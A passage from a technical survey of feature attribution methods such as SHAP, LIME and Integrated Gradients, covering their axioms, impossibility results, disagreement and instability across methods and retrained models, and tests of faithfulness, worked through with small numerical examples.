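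They also say that DeepLIFT gives unused features 0. We can build a counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues' two ReLU networks, which agree on every input. Subtracting the second network from the first gives a network that always outputs 0 and depends on neither feature. DeepLIFT's attributions subtract as well, so it assigns −0.5 to x₁ and +0.5 to x₂. If we add a rescaled copy of this network to x₁ + x₂, DeepLIFT violates symmetry in the same way.

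Sarpong and Commey don't describe leave-one-out or LIME as consistent. A leave-one-out attribution is one of the feature's own contributions, so it can fall only if that contribution falls. The LIME entries assume the kernel from the sickness score example, with no cap on the number of features. With a kernel width of about 1.2, fever's weight is a weighted average of its contributions, ⅔ × (−3) + ⅓ × 5 = −⅓. Such an average can't break consistency either. In practice, LIME samples its inputs and usually keeps only a few features, so an individual explanation may break several of these axioms. Kernel SHAP remains complete even when it samples, but sampling error can break consistency.

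The table also shows that completeness, not consistency, rules out leave-one-out and this version of LIME. Someone who doesn't need the attributions to add up to a particular total has little reason, on these axioms alone, to prefer Shapley values to either method.

### What the uniqueness theorems take as given

All of these theorems apply only after someone has chosen a value function. Young's theorem starts from a fixed one, and Lundberg and Lee state theirs for a given way of filling in absent features. Fever gets +1 with the no-symptom reference and −0.5 with marginal removal. Both values come from rules that satisfy the axioms, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one value function to another.

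The theorems for Integrated Gradients likewise take the reference as given, and some also assume a method that follows a single path. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the reference with the model x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ when the reference is (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 when the reference is (1, 0).

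## What the axioms do not guarantee

Suppose a model has a single feature t, the reference is t = 0 and the input is t = 1. Compare f(t) = t with h(t) = 3t − 2t². Both functions return 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give t an attribution of 1 in both. At the input, f has a slope of 1, while h, which peaks at t = 0.75, has a slope of −1. A person who wants a higher output should therefore raise t in f and lower it in h, but can't tell which to do from the attribution.

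The 1 correctly measures credit, because the move from 0 to 1 accounts for the whole difference in output, but it doesn't show what a small change would do now. An attribution of 0 doesn't show this either, since t − t² gets 0 but has a slope of −1 at the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that made this kind of inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival measure.

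### A test with only the attributions as evidence

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about one feature of one input. The user wants to know how the output changes when that feature moves by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user must choose between them using only the attributions.

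Specificity is the probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Here, each is the lowest such probability over all models for which the relevant hypothesis is true.

The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the reference data lie outside the interval of width δ on either side. A single training case out there is enough. The other is that the class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with any simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition and linear models don't. For every complete and linear method, it then follows that

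specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. No way of interpreting the attributions does better in the worst case. The "impossibility" in the title refers to this inference. Completeness and linearity are compatible, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal satisfy both.

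The proof extends the example of f and h. For any behaviour near the input and any number chosen as the attribution, we can adjust the model outside the interval until its output at the input, minus its average output on the reference data, equals that number. If there are other features, the model can ignore them, and by linearity the feature gets the same attribution as in a one-feature model. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore get identical attributions. The same construction can give completely different attributions to two models that are identical near the input.

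In this theorem, a method is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Conditional Shapley values break this rule when features are related, as in the example where an unused copy of a feature got an attribution of 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover them, but they do no better on f and h.

### How often the inference fails

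A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead people about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues first averaged over the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the input fixed at 1 and the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, and suppose the reference cases average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. About 30% of draws fall between these thresholds, where the attribution has the wrong sign.

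The claimed error rate for the whole family is between 25% and 50%, but the rate can be much lower, depending on the reference. A single reference case at 0.9 meets the stated condition, yet it gives the wrong sign less than 1% of the time, because a reference that close to the input makes the attribution behave much like a slope.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They asked whether raising the feature raised the output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

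The poor result for the direction of change probably comes partly from the rule used to read the attributions, which treats a high attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even for a linear model. If a feature has a weight of 3 and an average of 10, an input with a value of 8 gets a marginal Shapley value of −6, although raising the feature would raise the output. A user who knows the average could recover the weight by dividing −6 by −2, the difference between the value and the average. The rule's failure for values below the reference may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average, since no value is below the minimum. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the attributions at a known input.

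The image experiments have a different weakness. They tested changes to single pixels, but few people use a heatmap to find out how changing one pixel would affect the model's output.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the altered inputs that would answer it. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 changes the output, and a change of 0.01 would matter. If the output can't move by more than 1 per unit of the feature, it can't change by 0.01 and return to its original value between runs spaced 0.01 apart. Running the model with the feature raised by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 will therefore detect any change of 0.01 or more.

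The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features a question covers. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of sensitive models without any false alarms. The calculation also requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. A tree ensemble has no such limit because its output jumps, but its split thresholds are stored in the model, so one run between each neighbouring pair of thresholds is enough to answer the question for a single feature.

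### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism compares Shapley values with sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that guarantee an output. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason with no superfluous members. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva found Boolean functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

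Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example with a numerical output:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has both features at 1. Since x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If the four rows are equally common, v is 0.75 with neither feature, 1 with x₁ alone, 1.25 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. Adding x₁ first raises v by 0.25 and adding it second lowers v by 0.25, so x₁ gets 0, while the irrelevant x₂ gets 0.25.

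*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that Shapley values have other definitions. But using a fixed reference of (0, 0) doesn't help here, because x₁ then gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1.

For Boolean functions, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a construction that joins two copies of a rule with a switch. For example, let the rule return 1 unless its first feature is 0 and its second is 1. One copy uses features a and b, the other uses c and d, and a fifth feature s selects the copy: a and b if s = 0, c and d if s = 1. When all five features are 1, the output is 1. The smallest sets that guarantee it are {c, s} and {a, c}, so b and d are irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are:

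| Feature | Relevant? | Value function: average output | Value function: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| b | no | −0.042 | 0 |
| c | yes | 0.292 | 0.667 |
| d | no | −0.083 | 0 |
| s | yes | 0 | 0.167 |

With the usual value function, the switch gets a score of 0 and both irrelevant features get nonzero scores. Similar constructions produce functions with this problem for arbitrarily many features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous and differentiable models that also have it. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a small decision tree that predicts how many activities a student takes up. With suitably chosen outputs, the only feature that matters for the prediction gets a score of 0.

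In these examples, though, "irrelevant" means irrelevant while the other features keep their present values. In the two-feature table, changing x₂ changes the output by 2 whenever x₁ is 0. A Shapley value takes those cases into account because it explains why the output is 1 instead of the average, 0.75. The examples therefore show that a person who reads a 0 as "this feature played no part" can be badly mistaken, but not that the Shapley values divide the credit wrongly. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP, but we can't tell from constructed examples how many of those conclusions would change.

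Their repair keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) identifies as the sole cause of the problem. The new v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, so a feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The last column of the table above gives the scores for the switch.

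The new scores no longer show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, and numerical outputs need a tolerance for when two values count as the same. Sufficiency is hard to check in complex models such as ensembles, so the group's software checks it there only on a sample of cases, and an insufficient set can pass if the sample contains no exception. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also replaces the Shapley value with other indices from voting theory. One of these, the Deegan–Packel index, splits credit equally within each minimal sufficient reason and averages over the reasons. It gives 1/2 to c and 1/4 each to a and s.

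### Whether credit should add up

Kumar and colleagues question the axioms themselves in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They see little reason to require linearity unless the models are additive. In their example, a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of 0, and every feature gets an equal share of the output. If the features are 10 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each feature gets 1. Yet raising the 0.2 by 0.1 adds 1 to the output, while raising the 10 by 0.1 adds only 0.02.

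The equal split is easy to defend as a division of credit, because replacing either factor with its average reduces the product to 0. Rejecting linearity isn't enough to avoid the equal split, because Young's theorem doesn't need linearity. A critic also has to give up consistency, symmetry or completeness.

*Feature Importance* (2023) objects to completeness, arguing that importance needn't be additive when features interact, and questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Kumar and colleagues answer this for the whole set of values, which together explain why the model returned f(x) rather than its average output. But the average may be an odd comparison, since the average sickness score is 3 and no patient scores 3.

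Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer to name necessary causes. In their example, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, people would name the temperature as the cause, since neither mutation was necessary. They consider this fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit among causes. The conflict seems milder, because when the beetle is compared with a reference case that has none of the three causes, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6.

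Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, found a problem with using Shapley values to rank features. They judge a ranking by adding features in that order and summing the values along the way, so a good ranking reaches high values early. They proved that, with three or more features, value functions with the same Shapley values can have different best rankings. Here is a small case:

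| Features present | Additive | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1 in both columns. In the additive column, the order 1, 2, 3 is best, with a sum of 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In the altered column, that order scores 11 because feature 1 is now worth nothing by itself, and starting with feature 2 scores 13.

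Li and colleagues blame linearity, which prevents a large set of differences between value functions from affecting a method's output. Any method loses information when it reduces seven values to three numbers, but a nonlinear one allows more choice over what is lost. Their alternatives drop linearity and completeness and look for the additive function that best fits all the values. In their experiments, these methods showed promise at ranking, compared with variants of the Shapley value that drop only completeness.

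### When an explanation rules something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether a user learns anything from an explanation beyond what the prediction shows. The user starts with a class of models that might include the real one. The prediction narrows the class to the models that return this output for this input, and the explanation narrows it to those that would also produce this explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other cases, it has a positive probability of ruling out a pattern of outputs across the sample that the prediction left possible.

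| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP, marginal | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for most cases it covers | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |

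A rule without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth because it fixes the class throughout a region. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is informative for the same reason, but search methods used in practice don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

When features are continuous, an input's SHAP values may reveal nothing about the model's outputs on a random sample of other cases. Marginal Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the input, and a random sample almost never contains such a point. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around each sampled case and return any value there without changing the Shapley values. This is true even of additive models built from such trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Knowing the contribution of a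 blood pressure of 150 reveals nothing about the contribution of 151 if the model can jump between any two values. Explaining any finite number of cases doesn't remove the problem.

For yes-or-no features, by contrast, suppose we know only that the patient with both fever and cough scores 2 and that each symptom has an attribution of +1 relative to the no-symptom reference. We can infer that a patient with no symptoms scores 0 and that fever alone and cough alone give the same score, but not what that score is.

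These results also qualify the claim by Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The claim holds for any one model, but how small the changes must be depends on the model, since a function can be steep at the input and flat a very short distance away.

Günther and colleagues deny that their results make explanations wrong or useless, and they still recommend using explanations to explore data and debug code. Their standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, whereas a doctor or an engineer may be content with what is likely. Yet an explanation can meet this standard and still reveal little. An ensemble of 500 trees with six levels each is equivalent to one tree with at most 3,000 levels, but that limit is so loose that it may rule out almost none of the possible patterns of outputs. Günther and colleagues leave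 measuring how much an explanation reveals to later work.

Extra facts about the model can let a user conclude much more from an explanation. For h, the gradient at t = 1 is −1, which alone guarantees nothing about the output at any fixed distance from that point. If the developer also discloses that the slope never changes by more than 4 per unit of t, the user can conclude that the output falls as t increases from 0.75 to 1.25. The function h peaks at t = 0.75, the lower end of that range.

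## How often explanations disagree

The methods described so far have given fever four different numbers for the same patient, who has both symptoms and a score of 2:

| Fever's attribution | Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Leave-one-out | How does this patient's score compare with that of someone who has only the cough? |
| −1/3 | LIME, kernel width 1.2 | What is fever's weight in the linear model that best fits the four kinds of patient, when those most like this one count more? |
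| −0.5 | Shapley values, marginal removal | What is fever's share of the gap between this patient and the average patient? |
| +1 | Shapley values, no-symptom reference | What is fever's share of the gap between this patient and someone with no symptoms? |

Each number is a correct answer to a different question, but a doctor who ran two of these methods might see −3 and +1 side by side with nothing to indicate that the questions differ.

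### What practitioners count as disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree on real models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

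All but one of them thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so different values alone did not count as a disagreement. They cared more about whether two methods picked the same top features, gave them the same signs and put them in the same order. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign:

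- **Feature agreement** is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that appear in the same position in both.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that appear in both with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures compare whole rankings. **Rank correlation** runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and **pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. For the sickness score, leave-one-out and Shapley values with a no-symptom reference have a feature agreement of 1, because there are only two features to pick, but a sign agreement of 0.

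### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used four datasets: two of tabular data, one of news sentences and one of photographs.

One neural network was trained on seven features of criminal defendants from the COMPAS data. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on data with 20 features of loan applicants.

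The comparison on news sentences used each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, so the two methods typically put about one word, or none, in the same position. This measure is strict. If two lists are identical except that one is moved down a place, their rank agreement is 0 even though they share ten words. Some methods did share many of their top words, such as plain gradients and gradient times input, which had 61% in common.

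On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The two comparisons differ in both method and feature size, so they don't show which matters more.

A newer comparison on loan data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model as a whole. The two methods ordered 20 of the 28 possible pairs of these shared features the same way, which is not significantly better than chance. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, eleventh.

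### How people choose

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings were most strongly correlated. Even so, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses.

Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

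Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two would measure faithfulness. The article's figure of 86% for practitioners who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

### Why the methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced much of the disagreement to a common structure. They showed that eight methods all fit a linear model g to the complex model f around the input x₀:

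g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood in which g should imitate f. The loss ℓ measures how badly g imitates f. Some methods compare the two models' outputs, and others compare their slopes. The last column gives the result for fever in the sickness score, using the smooth version where the method needs it.

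| Method | Neighbourhood | Compares | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | points extremely close to the input | slopes | −3 |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus random noise | slopes | −3 |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | the input plus random noise | outputs | −3 |
| Gradient times input | the last stretch of the line from the reference | slopes | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | the whole line from the reference | slopes | +1 |
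| Leave-one-out | single features removed | outputs | −3 |
| LIME | sets of features removed, with more weight near the input | outputs | −1/3 |
| Kernel SHAP | sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | outputs | +1 |

For the methods that compare slopes, the single slope that minimizes squared error is the average slope in the neighbourhood, which for Integrated Gradients is the +1 found earlier. LIME and Kernel SHAP use the same four patients and the same loss, so the difference between −1/3 and +1 comes only from the weights.

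This structure also fits a pattern in the COMPAS results. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed. The methods within each pair differ only in how wide the neighbourhood is.

Han and colleagues list DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM among the methods that don't fit the framework. It also doesn't produce the −0.5 in the opening table, because the versions they analyse set removed features to zero instead of using marginal removal.

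### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in the simple class G can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its loss reaches at least d in another. This is because the explanation is itself a member of G, so its loss must reach at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

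For the sickness score, we can compare what each surrogate predicts for every kind of patient:

| Surrogate | Neither symptom | One symptom | Both symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, −3 per symptom | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| LIME, −1/3 per symptom | 3.56 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Kernel SHAP, +1 per symptom | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest worst-case error | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Leave-one-out is exact for this patient and for anyone with just one symptom, but it is 8 points too high for someone with neither. Kernel SHAP is off by at most 4 points. No linear model can get its largest error below the 2 points in the last row, so d is 4 with squared error.

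The theorem sets no limit when f is linear, because d is then 0 and one explanation can fit everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a minimum test of a method, which should recover the model whenever the model belongs to the simple class.

Methods can disagree even about a linear model if they report different quantities. For f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 10, plain gradients give 3 and 1, so a ranks first, while gradient times input gives 3 and 10, so b ranks first. Both results are correct. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider a disagreement informative only if both methods use the same value function, reference, path and distribution of altered inputs. They advise users to check first that the methods explain the same output with the same features.

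Developers can also change a model so that its explanations agree more. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained a network with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%, where random rankings would agree on 50%. On another dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The researchers suggest that the penalty pushes the network towards a linear function, which would explain why other methods agreed more too. However, this produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain the original one.

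### The same method, run twice

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. In their example, a model rejects a loan application. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run, on the same model and applicant, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The runs differ mainly in the random draw of 100 background cases used to fill in absent features, although Kernel SHAP's choice of feature subsets can also vary.

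This is largely sampling error, and a larger background sample can reduce it but takes more computation. Replacing the sample with a few cluster averages takes less. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs more alike but could move the results away from those for the full background data. They also retrained the model with different random seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on smaller datasets, and less on larger ones.

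### Different models, same prediction

Two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and compared SHAP values for cases on which all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' values was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. On income data, sex was among the logistic regression's top features but not among those of XGBoost, so an auditor could reach different conclusions about the two models.

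This disagreement may be the right outcome, since the models are different functions. Models that predict the same class can also give it very different probabilities. Thackshanaramana B attributes the disagreement to the kind of model rather than to randomness in training, partly because XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical explanations. But by default XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random during training, and without that sampling the seed has no effect, so those models were probably identical.

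### Retraining and the limits of a ranking

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turned on random sampling and trained 50 XGBoost models with different random seeds on a breast cancer dataset. Two of the features, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order by average SHAP value flipped across the models at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

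A short argument shows why no single ranking can fix this. Suppose perimeter has the higher attribution in one model and area has it in another. We want a ranking that is faithful, meaning that it matches the order of the attributions in each model. We also want it to be stable, meaning that it is the same for both models, and to order every pair of features. It must then put either perimeter or area first, and whichever it puts first, it is unfaithful to one of the models. (Caraker and colleagues call the last condition completeness, but it is unrelated to the axiom that attributions add up.)

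This argument uses nothing specific to SHAP. It assumes only that two such models exist and nearly restates that assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining produces them. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each ranking of the two has probability ½, ignoring ties. Two retrained models then disagree with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Real features are rarely that symmetrical. Correlation alone doesn't make the ranking unstable, because the features must also be about equally important. On one loan dataset, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features but no instability.

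*The Attribution Impossibility* reports a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each. It counts a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, partly because more features mean more pairs that could flip. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets in which the most important feature changes, but a flip anywhere in the ranking was enough to count.

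### Results that need more assumptions

Caraker and colleagues verified their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The short argument needs only the two models that disagree, but several of their other results also rely on axioms about how training behaves.

One such result is that in gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree splits on gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of a feature whose correlation with it is ρ. This assumes that attributions are proportional to the number of splits on each feature, and that the first feature takes a particular share of those splits. For ρ = 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3. In experiments by Caraker and colleagues, the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Trained models satisfy the proof's axioms only loosely, and Caraker and colleagues describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude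 predictions.

### Averaging over retrained models

Their remedy, called DASH, is to train many models with different seeds and average the sizes of their SHAP values. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average attributions and σ the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between them. With M models, the average difference has a standard error of σ/√M. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, one needs about

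M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. In the experiment, the flip rate for this pair was 45% with one model, 30% with averages of 25 models, and 0% with averages of 50. But it had only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones and could not have flipped.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that no unbiased method can be more stable than a plain average. This is true if attributions are normally distributed across models, but a median can be more stable if a few models give extreme values.

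In a simulation with 6,602 rejected loan applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging explanations across models gave every applicant a stable answer, but for 12% of them that answer included a tie between income features such as salary and bonus. Two interchangeable features tie because their averages converge.

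A tie is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting an outcome, because it shows that the data don't favour either one. It is less useful to the applicant, because the explanation averages over 25 models and the lender uses only one of them, which may have relied mostly on salary. The lender could avoid this mismatch by using the average prediction of all 25 models, since by linearity the Shapley values of that average are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values.

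A method can also give stable explanations because it is insensitive to the model. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first for essentially every wine in a test set, across 27 models with nearly equal accuracy. SHAP's explanations varied more among the models. The models may really share a dominant feature, but LIME's linear surrogates also tended to select the same feature regardless of the model.

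In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a reliability score of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is now the average change in an explanation after a small disturbance, such as noise in the input or retraining. They intend the score to complement tests of faithfulness. It cannot replace them, because a method that returned the same numbers for every input and every model would score a perfect 1.

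## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually have no known right answer against which to check an explanation of a trained model, which makes many of these disagreements hard to settle. Instead, they test for a result that should follow if the explanation is faithful. For example, the model's output should fall when they remove the features with the highest attributions.

### Deleting and inserting features

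The deletion test replaces features one at a time with a supposedly neutral value, such as zero or black, starting with the feature that has the highest attribution. The tester records the output after each step and adds up the results. A low total is good, because if the ranking is faithful, the first replacements should remove most of the support for the prediction. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high total is good.

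For the earlier linear model f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, plain gradients ranked a first and gradient times input ranked b first. If each deleted input is replaced with zero, deleting a and then b gives outputs of 10 and 0, which total 10. Deleting b and then a gives outputs of 3 and 0, which total 3. Gradient times input scores better because its total is lower.

A good score means that the ranking begins with features the output depends on, at least for that replacement value. The score doesn't measure the size of the attributions, because the test uses only their order. In the sickness score example, every method so far that treats the symptoms alike gives them equal attributions. Deleting the symptoms in either order produces outputs of 5 and then 0, so attributions of −3 and +1 get the same test score.

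In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) study how much the replacement value matters. For a linear model with zero as the replacement, they prove that the best order ranks features by weight times value. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all produce that order. They argue that if the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the best order depends on the weights alone, which favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

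The second proof needs a correction. Such noise raises a feature by ½ on average, so in the example, changing *a* first raises the output to 14.5, while changing *b* first raises it only to 13.5. Since low scores are supposed to be good, the test favors changing *b* first. The result holds if the tester instead subtracts the noise or scores the size of the change. In all of these versions, a feature's present value no longer matters, so the choice of replacement can still determine which method wins.

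The deletion ranking also changed heavily with the replacement in real networks, when Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on an image classifier using over 2,000 photographs. Anyone promoting a method could therefore pick a replacement that favours it. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the network's training data. The insertion test starts with such an image, so it favours whichever method most quickly restores input resembling the training data.

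More realistic replacements can restore the evidence that was deleted. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it may paint more snow. Among the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information also made the images stranger. They propose using an image optimized so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zero. It gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the images realistic, but each network needs its own image.

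One could also train the model to handle gaps in its input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain interventions, such as masking text, and the model was trained on such interventions. This condition is sensible for new models but doesn't help much with existing ones.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences an explanation selected had a limited effect on a language model's output, because the model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. A small effect in such a test may therefore mean that the model drew on its training, even if the explanation selected the right sentences.

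### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019 to test the numbers as well as their order. The tester draws a change I to the input x from some chosen distribution. The attributions φ predict that the output will fall by φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

INFD = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

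A low score on this test means that the attributions accurately predict the effects of the chosen changes, so the result depends on which changes are chosen. For the patient with both symptoms, removing one symptom raises the model's score by 3, while removing both lowers it by 2.

| Removals tested | Leave-one-out, −3 each | LIME, −1/3 each | Shapley, +1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symptom at a time | 0 | 7.1 | 16 |
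| Both together | 64 | 7.1 | 0 |
| All three, equally likely | 21.3 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

Each explanation scores best in one row. In the last row, the best possible pair of attributions is −1/3 and −1/3. Infidelity is a regression error, so the choice of the distribution of changes nearly determines which method scores best.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed another pair of tests for explanations that select a set R of words or other features. Let s be the model's score for the class it originally predicted.

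- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(only R kept). Low is good, because the selected features should support the prediction by themselves.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(R removed). High is good, because the prediction should suffer without them.

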